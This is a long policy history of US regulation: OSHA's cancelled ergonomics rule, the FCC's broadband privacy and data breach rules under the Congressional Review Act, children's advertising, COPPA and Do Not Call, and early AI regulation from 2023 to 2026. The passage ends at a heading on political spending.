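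The most disputed part of the workplace injury rule concerned pay. An injured worker on light duties would keep full pay, and one who had to stay at home would get 90 percent for up to 90 days. State workers' compensation schemes typically pay about two-thirds. The 1970 law that created OSHA forbids the agency to override those schemes, so opponents had a serious legal argument against this part, regardless of the scientific evidence.

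The two sides' estimates of the cost were more than twenty times apart:

| Who made the estimate | Yearly cost | Cost per covered worker |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA | $4.5 billion | about $44 |
| Business groups | $100 billion or more | about $1,000 or more |

OSHA expected the rule to prevent about 460,000 injuries a year, with annual benefits of $9.1 billion. The business estimate of the cost is hard to believe for a rule whose main duties began only after an injury. But the cost would have exceeded the expected benefits if it had been a little over twice OSHA's estimate. A study for the Small Business Administration, a federal agency, had put the cost of the 1999 proposal at 2.5 to 15 times OSHA's figure. The true cost was never known because employers never had to comply.

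The National Academy's review, published in January 2001, found that heavy physical work raises the risk of these injuries and that well-designed changes to jobs can reduce it. This weakened the claim that OSHA had relied on junk science, but it did not show that the agency had set the right triggers or estimated their cost correctly.

Congress voted to cancel the rule two months later. All 50 Republicans and six Democrats in the Senate voted for the resolution on 6 March, the House then passed it by 223 to 206, and Bush signed it on 20 March.

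If OSHA had finished the rule by the spring of 2000, the fresh review period would not have covered it. The Bush administration would have had to repeal it through a new rulemaking, with reasons that judges could examine, and a later president could have restored it. The opponents who called it a "midnight" rule had helped to delay it with their own riders. But the riders do not explain the first five years, when OSHA was free to publish a proposal and did not.

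### What OSHA has done since

In 2002 the Labor Department announced that it would rely on voluntary guidelines for particular industries, and OSHA published them for nursing homes, grocery shops, poultry plants and shipyards. OSHA can also cite an employer under the "general duty" clause of the 1970 law, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. Inspectors must prove each case separately and show that a practical remedy exists, and OSHA has seldom used the clause against ergonomic injuries. The best-known recent cases concerned Amazon, which agreed in December 2024 to pay $145,000 and to take ergonomic measures across its American warehouses.

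OSHA has not proposed another ergonomics rule in more than 25 years, although the Act would allow one that differed substantially from the first. The Bush administration did not want one. Under Obama the agency had sympathetic leaders, but in 2010 it proposed only to add a column for these injuries to the forms on which employers already record accidents. Its head assured employers that the column was not a first step towards a wider ergonomics rule. OSHA withdrew the proposal in January 2011, and at the end of that year Congress used a rider to stop the agency from reviving it.

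The column is better evidence of lasting caution than the absence of a new rule, because a change of leadership cannot explain why officials who cared about these injuries ruled out a new standard in advance. They may have feared Congress more than the legal ban, since the rider blocked even a change to a form.

State governments did little to replace the federal rule. California has had a narrow rule since 1997, Washington State's voters repealed a broader one in 2003, and Minnesota passed a law for warehouses, meatpacking and health care in 2023. Lost-time injuries of this kind still fell by about half, to some 270,000 in 2018. But other lost-time injuries fell almost as fast, so the decline is weak evidence of whether the rule was needed.

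### The broadband privacy rule

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone companies as "common carriers", which must serve the public on fair terms and are exempt by law from the FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices. In 2015 the FCC put internet providers in the same category, mainly so that it could stop them from blocking or slowing websites. That decision also ended the FTC's authority over their internet service, and the FCC wrote its own privacy rule to replace the FTC's oversight.

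The FCC adopted the rule in October 2016 by three votes to two. It required providers to:

- explain clearly what data they collected and how they used and shared it
- get a customer's agreement before using or sharing sensitive data, which included browsing history, location, health and financial details and the content of messages
- let customers opt out of the use of less sensitive data
- take reasonable steps to keep data secure
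- tell customers about a data breach within 30 days.

Providers objected that the FTC did not require Google and Facebook to get consent before using browsing data. This complaint was fair but incomplete. Supporters of the rules answered that a customer can leave a website but often has only one or two providers to choose from, and that a provider can see at least which sites its customers visit.

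Congress could have settled the argument by writing one standard for everybody, but a resolution under the Congressional Review Act can only reject a rule. The House passed the broadband privacy resolution by 215 votes to 205, and President Trump signed it on 3 April 2017. The rule's consent requirements had not yet taken effect, so the resolution cancelled a protection that customers had not yet received.

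### Who has watched the providers since

For the next 14 months, internet providers were still common carriers, so the FTC could not police their internet service. The FCC had no detailed privacy rules for that service, because the 2007 rules it had brought back were written for telephone records. In June 2018, the FCC's decision to stop treating providers as common carriers took effect, and the FTC regained its power over them.

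The FTC can act against a provider that breaks a privacy promise, with the same limits as in its cases against other companies. It studied six large providers and reported in 2021 that many collected more data than customers would expect and combined it across their services. Some let advertisers target people by race or sexual orientation. The report did not lead to a rule.

The FCC reclassified the providers again in 2024, but in January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the agency had no power to do so. The FTC therefore oversees broadband privacy once more, along with a few states. Maine has required providers to get consent since 2020.

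The FCC still regulates telephone service. The industry's challenge to one of its telephone rules has become the first real test of the ban on rules similar to those Congress has cancelled.

### The data breach rule

In December 2023 the FCC revised its rules on what telephone companies must do when someone gains access to customers' data. Industry groups sued, arguing that the breach section of the cancelled 2016 rule had been substantially the same. The versions compare as follows:

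| | 2007 | 2016, cancelled in 2017 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Calling and billing records | The same, plus any information that can be linked to a person or device | The same as 2007, plus listed items such as government ID numbers and passwords |
| Accidental disclosure counts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agencies the company must tell | FBI and Secret Service | FBI, Secret Service and FCC | FBI, Secret Service and FCC |
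| Deadline for telling customers | None | 30 days | 30 days |

In August 2025 a three-judge panel of the Sixth Circuit upheld the 2023 rule by two votes to one. The Act bars judicial review of any action "under this chapter", so the judges first had to decide whether they could consider the argument. All three agreed that they could, because the FCC had issued the rule under its own statute, not under the Act.

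The majority then compared the 2023 rule with the whole 2016 rule, because Congress had named all of it in its resolution. It found the two plainly different, since most of the 2016 rule concerned consent, notices and security, while the 2023 rule dealt only with breaches. The judges added that the breach sections also differed. The 2023 version was less specific about what a notice to customers must contain, and it made an exception for employees who see data in good faith.

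Judge Richard Griffin, dissenting, pointed out that the Act defines a rule as "the whole or a part" of an agency's statement. If Congress cancels a rule with parts A, B, C and D, he wrote, the majority's reading would let the agency issue A and B in one order and C and D in another. The majority replied that Congress could avoid this by naming the parts it rejects. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reports a response from Michael Fragoso, a former Senate lawyer who helped draft the 2017 resolution. He says Senate rules did not allow such a specific resolution, and that Congress understood it was cancelling the breach section too.

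Griffin has the stronger argument on the narrow comparison, because the new breach section restored nearly everything that the 2016 version had added to the 2007 rules, with small exceptions. But his approach would create a harder problem if it became law, because an agency could never reissue any provision of a rule that Congress had cancelled. Max Sarinsky argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Congress Disapproved an Omnibus Rule* (2026) that large rules contain dozens or hundreds of provisions, many of which no member of Congress objected to or even noticed. He adds that agencies under both parties had always compared whole rules, as had the only other appeals court to consider the question.

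Earlier cases fit Sarinsky's account. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Review Act Issues for the 117th Congress*, agencies had reissued two cancelled rules by early 2021. The Labor Department's rule let states drug-test some people who claim unemployment benefits. The Securities and Exchange Commission's rule made oil, gas and mining companies disclose payments to governments. A statute still required the commission to have such a rule, so it wrote a milder one. The agencies issued both new rules under Trump, who had signed the cancellations, and Congress let them stand. These cases show that the ban leaves room for a different rule on the same subject, but not what happens when an agency tries to restore what Congress rejected.

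### The full court takes the case

On 31 July 2026, a majority of the Sixth Circuit's 16 active judges voted to rehear the case, and the court's order cancelled the August 2025 ruling (*Ohio Telecom Ass'n et al. v. FCC et al*, 2026). The judges heard argument in October and put hard questions to both sides (Neenan, 2026, *Judges Probe Bounds of Congressional Review Act*). They did not appear to have ruled by early December.

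The FCC is still defending the rule in court, although Brendan Carr, now its chairman, voted against it in 2023 because he thought the 2017 cancellation barred it. Under him the FCC has said only that it is reviewing the rule. One possible reason for defending it is that the court's 2025 ruling also interpreted the FCC's power over telephone companies' "practices" very broadly. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the challengers complain that the FCC has already relied on that interpretation in a proposal about where companies put their call centres and what languages the staff speak.

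If the industry wins, an agency that puts many provisions into one rule will risk losing all of them for good. Issuing them separately would be safer, because Congress would have to vote separately to cancel each one. If the FCC wins, Congress can still cancel a rule, but the agency can reissue it in parts once a friendlier president takes office.

### Cancellations since January 2025

Congress cancelled 22 rules in 2025, more than in all earlier years combined. According to Sarinsky, resolutions under the Act make up nearly a fifth of the laws passed by the current Congress, and DeSilver (2026), in *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive*, counts 121 laws by mid-October 2026. Those figures imply at most two or three more cancellations in 2026, as one would expect once Congress can no longer use the Act to cancel the last administration's rules.

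Congress has also used the Act to cancel decisions that agencies had not treated as rules. In December 2025 Trump signed resolutions against federal land-use plans for parts of Alaska, Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming, the first time a president had done so. The 60-day clock starts only when Congress receives a rule, and agencies had never submitted these plans. An old decision that was never submitted may therefore stay open to cancellation for years. Congress had already cancelled a five-year-old guidance document on car loans this way in 2018. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) argues that this wider use breaks the law and endangers long-settled decisions. Because the Act limits judicial review, courts may have little chance to rule on whether the practice is legal.

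Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Implications of the Midterms for the Congressional Review Act* (2026). From January they can block Republican resolutions and pass their own, but Trump can veto those. Few cancellations are therefore likely before the next president takes office in January 2029. Any rule that agencies finish after about the summer of 2028 could then be at risk.

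## Rules that Congress backed: children's television, children's online privacy and Do Not Call

Congress has also acted quickly to help a regulator, as in September 2003, when both houses voted to restore the national Do Not Call registry two days after a judge struck it down. In the 1990s, Congress had ordered rules on television commercials for children and on the personal details that websites collect from children, both subjects close to the failed proceeding of 1978.

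### A cap on commercials

During the 1970s the FCC discouraged stations from overloading children's programmes with commercials. It dropped that policy in 1984, and in 1987 an appeals court told it to justify the change better. In 1988 President Reagan refused to sign a bill restoring limits. Congress then passed the *Children's Television Act of 1990* by voice vote in both houses. Officials under President George H. W. Bush thought the law infringed broadcasters' free speech, but Bush let it take effect without his signature.

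Congress set the advertising caps in the statute, at 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 minutes on weekdays. The FCC had 30 days to start its rulemaking and 180 days to finish, and it could not change the caps before 1993. The FCC's *Consumer Guide* gives the same figures for programmes aimed at children of 12 and under.

A cap on advertising time in children's programmes avoided most of the problems that had defeated the FTC's staff. Nobody had to decide which foods were too sugary, or whether a four-year-old understands a sales pitch. Advertisers continued to fund the programmes, which Congress listed as a benefit in its findings. The cap misses children who watch adult programmes, as most do, but it doesn't keep any advertising from adults. It is also a much smaller reform than the petitioners of 1977 wanted, since it limits the amount of advertising children see but not its content.

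The Act also required the FCC to consider, at each licence renewal, whether the station had kept to the caps and served children's educational needs. The FTC had never had that kind of power over broadcasters.

Congress had told the FCC to complete its work on "program-length commercials", cartoons such as "G.I. Joe" that promoted toys from start to finish. In November 1990 the FCC disappointed campaigners by proposing to treat a programme as a commercial only if it carried advertisements for the same product. Walsh (1990), in *New Federal Rules for Children's Television Draw Fire*, quotes Peggy Charren, whose group Action for Children's Television had petitioned the FTC in 1977, calling the definition "outrageous" because stations already could not show a G.I. Joe commercial during "G.I. Joe". But a broader definition would have been hard to write. Some people in the industry asked whether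 it would cover "Sesame Street", which had its own successful line of toys.

Stations also exploited the vague duty to educate children. In 1992 the Center for Media Education, a campaign group, found that some listed "The Jetsons" and "G.I. Joe" as educational. The FCC responded in 1996 by setting a standard of three hours of educational programmes a week. Programmes for viewers up to 16 count towards the standard, but the limits on commercials apply only to programmes for children 12 and under. Networks later met much of the standard with factual programmes for teenagers, which are allowed to carry more commercials.

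### Telephone calls to Santa Claus

The FTC did eventually ban one kind of advertising to children, the promotion of premium-rate telephone numbers. In the early 1990s, television commercials featuring Santa Claus or Popeye urged children to call and talk to the character. A call added $2 to the parents' telephone bill for its first minute, then 45 cents a minute after that.

The Commission sued some of the companies for unfairness. The cases fitted the 1980 unfairness test because the parents who paid had no way to control the charges, as Beales (2004) explains in *Competition, Advertising, and Health Claims*. Congress then passed a law on premium-rate calls in 1992. Under the resulting rule, companies may not advertise these services to children under 12, and must state in advertisements aimed at 12- to 17-year-olds that callers need a parent's permission.

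Beales, who ran consumer protection at the Commission when he gave this account, had worked on the children's advertising proceeding as a young economist. He argues that the later cases and rules succeeded because they addressed practices parents could not control. A parent can refuse to buy a cereal, but cannot stop a child from believing that a toy helicopter hovers by itself. The distinction is useful, but it understates how hard it is to refuse when a child sees thousands of commercials a year.

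### From one website to a statute

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act began with a complaint about a single website. The steps were as follows:

1. In May 1996 the Center for Media Education asked the FTC to act against KidsCom, a website for children, for deceptive practices.
2. In July 1997 the FTC (1997) staff answered that some of the site's practices had probably violated Section 5. KidsCom had changed its practices, and the staff did not recommend a lawsuit. Instead they published principles for all sites. According to the FTC announcement, a site deceives people if it says it wants a child's details for one purpose and also uses them for another that would matter to parents, unless it clearly tells a parent.
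3. In March 1998 the Commission surveyed more than 1,400 websites. Tech Monitor reported that 89 percent of the 212 children's sites collected personal information, 23 percent told children to ask their parents first, and fewer than 8 percent notified parents.
4. In June 1998 the FTC sent the results to Congress and recommended a law on children's data.
5. In October 1998 Congress passed the Act, four months after the report, as Pitofsky (1999), then the Commission's chairman, pointed out.
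6. In 1999 the Commission wrote the rule. Congress had given it one year, according to the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (1999), and had let it use the ordinary procedure instead of Section 18. The rule took effect in April 2000.

Pitofsky had also been a commissioner during the children's advertising proceeding. This time the Commission asked Congress for power before it proposed any rule, and it had figures that legislators could easily repeat. It also had Republican support. *Internet privacy rights*, in the Minnesota Daily, reported that Billy Tauzin, who chaired a House subcommittee on consumer protection, told websites to write their own privacy guidelines or "run the risk that Congress will do it for you". In September the FTC testified that the industry's efforts had not protected children adequately.

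The sequence alone cannot explain the success, because the Commission followed the same steps in 2000 when it asked for a privacy law covering adults, and Congress did not pass one. The difference was probably the subject. Few politicians wanted to defend collecting an eight-year-old's address, whereas the online advertising business depended on adults' data.

The Act applies to sites aimed at children under 13, and to other sites whose operators actually know a user is under 13. Operators must get a parent's verifiable consent before they collect the child's personal information. The "actual knowledge" test is the law's main weakness. The operator of a general-audience site can avoid many of the law's duties by not asking users' ages, or by banning under-13s and accepting whatever birth date a child types in. The law also doesn't protect anyone aged 13 to 17. The Senate voted 91–3 in 2024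 to extend protection to under-17s, but the House let the bill lapse. The Senate passed a new version unanimously in March 2026.

### The revised rule and the TikTok settlement

The Commission has updated the rule twice. In 2013 it extended the rule to advertising networks and plug-ins that collect data through children's sites. In January 2025, days before Trump took office, it approved a second revision. According to Mondaq's *FTC finally publishes amended COPPA rule* (2025), companies now need separate consent from parents before they disclose a child's data for purposes that are not integral to the service. Much targeted advertising falls into that category. The Commission could act because it had a statute, whereas in its 2022 notice on commercial surveillance it had only asked about such advertising.

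The revision survived the change of president. Ferguson had voted for it as a commissioner while criticising its timing and some details, and he published it as chairman, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Publishes Finalized Children Data Privacy Rule Amendments* (2025). Congress cancelled many other rules that year but not this one. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply, a timetable toy makers had requested, according to The Toy Association's *Updated COPPA Rule Requirements Take Effect April 22* (2026). In February 2026 the Commission said it would generally not penalise companies for collecting children's data without consent in order to check their age, according to Davis Polk's *FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement* (2026).

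The Act allows fines for a first violation, which gives the Commission more leverage than it has under Section 5 alone. Musical.ly, the app that became part of TikTok, paid $5.7 million in 2019. YouTube paid $170 million later that year, and Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed to pay $275 million in 2022. States can also sue under the Act, and Meta settled with 29 of them in August 2026.

The largest federal settlement is now in doubt. In August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that TikTok would pay $400 million to end a 2024 lawsuit, without a finding that it had broken the law. TikTok would pay $100 million of that only if a court cancelled the 2019 decree against Musical.ly. The decree imposes reporting and record-keeping duties until 2029, according to *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement* (Shepardson, 2026), so the company would in effect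 be paying to end this oversight three years early.

On 21 September the judge refused to end the TikTok consent decree because the government had not explained why he should, according to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reports that he rejected the whole settlement. The commissioners had cancelled the Rytr order themselves, but only a judge can end a court decree. An agency that expects its successors to be less strict therefore has a reason to put a settlement before a court.

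### Do Not Call

Timothy Muris helped end the FTC's rulemakings of the 1970s, and later, as chairman, created what is probably its most popular rule, Do Not Call. The Commission based the rule on a 1994 law in which Congress told it to prohibit abusive telemarketing, including patterns of unwanted calls that invade people's privacy. The law did not mention a national list. Since 1995 people had been able to ask each company separately to stop calling, but this was tedious and did little good. In 2002 the Commission proposed a single registry that telemarketers would have to check.

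More than 64,000 people and organisations commented. MacLeod and colleagues report that consumers and state enforcement officials generally supported the registry and that businesses opposed it. In March 2003 Congress let the Commission charge telemarketers fees to pay for the registry. Registration opened on 27 June, and by late September people had entered more than 50 million telephone numbers.

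On 23 September, a week before the registry was due to take effect, a federal judge in Oklahoma ruled that the FTC had no authority to create it. In 1991 Congress had let the FCC set up a national list, and the FCC had decided against it. The judge held that Congress had never given the FTC the same choice, and that letting it collect fees did not give it that authority. Tauzin introduced a bill the next day stating that the FTC had the authority. On 25 September the House passed it by 412 votes to 8 and the Senate by 95 to 0, and President George W. Bush signed it four days later.

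The FDA waited nine years for Congress to give it authority over cigarettes. Congress had a strong reason to act quickly on the FTC's Do Not Call registry, which had 50 million registrations, because nearly every member represented thousands of people who had signed up and expected the calls to stop.

On the same day that Congress voted, a federal judge in Colorado held that the registry violated the right to free speech, a question that a new statute could not settle. A restriction on truthful advertising must serve a substantial public interest, directly advance that interest and go no further than necessary. The registry blocked sales calls but let charities keep calling. The judge reasoned that a charity's call disturbs a household as much as a sales call does, so the government was choosing which speech people should hear.

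The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the registry operate while it considered the case, then upheld the rule in February 2004. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal. The appeals judges cited evidence that commercial callers caused most of the problem. They also stressed that the registry blocks calls only to people who have asked for that, so it does not come between a seller and a willing listener. The 1978 ban would have lacked this defence, because the adults in the audience had not asked anyone to remove the commercials.

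The registry was effective with companies that obeyed the law, though it did not cover political campaigns and companies could still call their recent customers. Fraudulent callers ignored it. Cheap internet calling later let them dial millions of numbers from abroad and hide their location, and in fiscal year 2017 the Commission received about 7 million complaints about unwanted calls. The Commission had foreseen a similar problem with email. When Congress asked it in 2003 to consider a Do Not Email list, Muris objected that senders could easily hide their identities and paid almost nothing for each message. The Commission never created the list.

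### What differed from 1978

Congress expressly authorized all three rules. It wrote the advertising caps itself, passed the privacy law at the Commission's request and approved the registry after the Commission had created it. But authority from Congress is partly the result of political support, so it cannot fully explain why these rules had the support that the children's advertising proposal lacked.

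The remedies better explain why Congress backed these rules. Each rule had one main requirement that voters could easily understand, whereas the FTC's staff had offered three main proposals and several smaller ones in 1978. Two of the later rules also left the decision to the people they protected. Parents decide whether to consent to the collection of a child's data, and households decide whether to register their numbers. It was hard for opponents to repeat the "national nanny" charge against a rule that required websites to ask parents.

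People could also see the benefit of Do Not Call. A family that registered its number could expect fewer calls within weeks. Less sugar advertising would have meant fewer cavities years later, and parents might never have connected the two.

There is less evidence that a divided industry helped. Businesses generally opposed the registry, and telemarketers fought it in two courts. The Commission's exemptions did reduce the number of opponents, since charities and companies with existing customers had less to lose. The privacy law likewise lets industry groups write their own codes of conduct for the Commission to approve. The 1978 proposal, by contrast, had united its opponents.

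None of these rules dealt with the subject of the original petitions, the advertising of unhealthy food to children. Beales doubted that anyone could define such food sensibly, and asked whether the Commission would want to allow advertisements for diet soft drinks but forbid them for fruit juice. In 2009 Congress asked the FTC and three other agencies to recommend nutritional standards for food marketed to children. The agencies published a draft of voluntary standards in 2011. Food and media companies lobbied against it, and that December Congress used a spending law to stop the agencies from finishing the standards without a cost-benefit analysis, and they never did finish them.

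## Early AI regulation and the reaction to it, 2023 to 2026

Governments began writing rules for the most capable AI systems in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the end of 2026 a president had revoked one set of rules, a governor had vetoed another, and legislators in Colorado and the European Union had rewritten or postponed their laws. Hardly any of the rules had been in force long enough for anyone to see how they worked. The outcome is still open, because American states have kept passing laws and support for federal regulation grew in 2026.

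### Biden's reporting duty

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it told federal agencies to write guidelines and study risks, but one part put a duty on companies. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), anyone developing a large general-purpose model that could threaten national security or public safety had to tell the Commerce Department about:

- training runs under way or planned, and how the company protected them from attack
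- who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and how they guarded them
- the results of safety tests, including whether the model could help people make biological weapons, exploit software flaws or copy itself.

Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a level that no publicly known model had reached. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. In theory, a cluster of that size could train a model at the threshold in just under twelve days.

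The reporting requirement was a light burden, since companies did not need permission to train or release anything. Its legal basis was bolder. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry, and collect information from it, for national defence. Republican critics said Congress had meant the act for wartime production and emergencies. No court settled the question. The Commerce Department collected some reports in 2024 and proposed a rule that September to make them quarterly, but never finalised it.

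President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised this in 2024, so opposition to AI regulation was part of the reason. But he also revoked dozens of Biden's other orders that day, on subjects from climate to immigration, and he might well have revoked a more modest AI order too. Congress had not voted on the order's reporting requirement or on its removal.

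### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature took up a stronger measure, SB 1047, introduced by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

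Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Some of the strongest objections concerned open models, which anyone can download and alter. Critics feared that developers would be held responsible for what strangers did with their models. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill. Over the summer, Wiener agreed to narrow the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. He also replaced a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, with a board inside an existing agency, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

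Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also criticised it for not considering whether a system was used in a risky setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the claim that there was "no problem here to solve".

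Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The two measures compare as follows:

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Developers with a model over 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required, with a duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm | Required; the company chooses its own methods, publishes them and must follow them |
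| Release | Forbidden if the model posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
| Turning models off | Developer must be able to | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Largest fines | A share of the cost of the computing power used in training | $1 million per violation |

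SB 53 still uses the size of a model to decide whom to regulate, which was Newsom's main objection to SB 1047. It differs more from SB 1047 in what it demands of developers. An expert panel he convened after the veto had recommended transparency, and he could say that he now had the evidence he had asked for. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an "intense lobbying campaign" against SB 1047, so it also seems likely that he found the bill's liability rules harder to accept than his veto message suggests.

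Under SB 53, a company can be fined chiefly for failing to publish or report what the law requires, or for breaking its own published commitments. This resembles the FTC's deception cases but improves on them, because a company can't avoid SB 53 by promising nothing.

New York has since passed the RAISE Act, which imposes duties much like SB 53's. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that a new Illinois law goes further and will require developers of the most capable models to hire independent auditors, and that California will soon designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. SB 53 had left out the outside audits in SB 1047, but the Illinois law brought them into state law less than two years after SB 1047 was vetoed.

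### Colorado rewrites its law

Colorado's law, passed in May 2024, dealt with ordinary uses of AI. It required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems did not discriminate unlawfully in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and medical care. Governor Jared Polis signed it with open reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They could not agree on changes, and in August 2025 they postponed the law to the end of June 2026.

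On 9 April 2026 Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law, arguing that it was unconstitutional. The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April, arguing that the law forced developers to discriminate. Three days later a federal judge ordered the state's attorney general not to enforce the law until the state had finished writing its rules and the court had ruled on the challenge. PPC Land (2026) reports that the Colorado House then voted 57–6, on 9 May, to repeal the law and replace it with rules on disclosure and consumer rights. The new rules take effect in January 2027, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation.

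Musk had backed SB 1047, so his lawsuit is poor evidence of hostility to all AI regulation. The lawsuit was also not the only reason for the revision, since the governor and many legislators had wanted one from the start. Colorado is the only one of these examples in which a court stopped the regulator, and the judge acted before the attorney general had brought any cases. The revision did not satisfy federal officials, and the FTC named the new version in its proposed statement on AI accuracy.

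### The European postponement

The European Union's AI Act is the most comprehensive of these laws. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and regulates "high-risk" systems, which include software for choosing job applicants and AI in machinery or medical devices. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. The rules were to apply in stages from February 2025.

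The high-risk rules depended on technical standards that did not exist. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the law. In May 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked the standards bodies to write the technical standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extension to August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the parliament's researchers keep up to date.

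In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, also asked for a two-year pause. That November the European Commission, which had drafted the original law, proposed amending it in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). Parliament approved the agreed text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Member states' governments also approved it, describing the change as a step towards "a more competitive European Union".

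The amendment to the EU AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It delayed the rules for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. Rules already in force remained, and legislators added bans on AI tools that make sexual images of people without consent and on AI-generated child abuse material. The duties on developers of general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI, had applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, as scheduled.

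The changes have not satisfied critics who think the act demands too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers them mostly cosmetic and says that Brussels has only gained time. She is right that the high-risk duties largely survive. Still, the outcome was mild for the Commission as a regulator. The institutions that wrote the law changed its timetable through the ordinary legislative procedure, and they did not punish the Commission by removing its powers, as Congress had done to the FTC in 1980.

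### The moratorium that failed 99 to 1

In the United States, opponents of state AI laws asked Congress to override them. In May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a large tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the moratorium argued that a company could not reasonably follow fifty different sets of rules. Critics answered that Congress had no federal rules to put in their place.

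Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but is limited to measures that affect federal money, so Ted Cruz of Texas made the proposed ban on state AI regulation a condition of broadband grants. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, agreed to a five-year version with exceptions and then abandoned it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

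The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. Opposition was still broad, and 40 state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors had written against the ban. When Congress overrode state rules on cigarette labels in 1965 and on chemicals in 2016, it supplied federal rules at the same time, but the moratorium included none. Even conservatives who disliked California's laws did not want to lose their own states' laws.

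Republican leaders looked for another bill to carry a ban that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They tried to attach it to the annual defence bill and failed again.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, set out a plan against state AI laws that he considered excessive. According to the text in the Federal Register (2025), it told:

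1. the Attorney General to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court
2. the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones, and to deny those states some of their federal broadband money as far as the law allows
3. other agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants
4. the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws
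5. the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI output
6. White House advisers to draft a federal law overriding state laws that conflict with the order.

The draft law was to leave in place state rules on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI, but that exception does not bind the task force.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the plan depends on judges and on statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. No statute gives the FCC explicit power over AI models, so a state could challenge an FCC disclosure standard under the major questions doctrine. Agencies can therefore overreach while trying to prevent regulation. The plan's main result in court so far is the Colorado case, which ended without a final ruling on the constitutional question.

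Congress has also retreated from the ten-year ban. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that a bipartisan House draft in June 2026 proposed overriding state laws for only three years. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the draft applied to laws on AI development, which would leave more room for state laws on how people use AI. The draft had not passed by early December.

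### Washington reaches for its old powers

The administration's position shifted in 2026, as models became better at breaking into computer systems. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that the government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

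On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine new models for 30 days before they share them with other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's revoked order, and that Congress might want to compare this voluntary approach with the compulsory suspension at Anthropic.

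Biden's order required reports but did not restrict any model. Seventeen months after revoking it, the government told a company to withdraw a model, without having published a threshold that would have let developers anticipate the decision. A company might reasonably have preferred the reporting duty to this.

### Political spending and the 2026 elections

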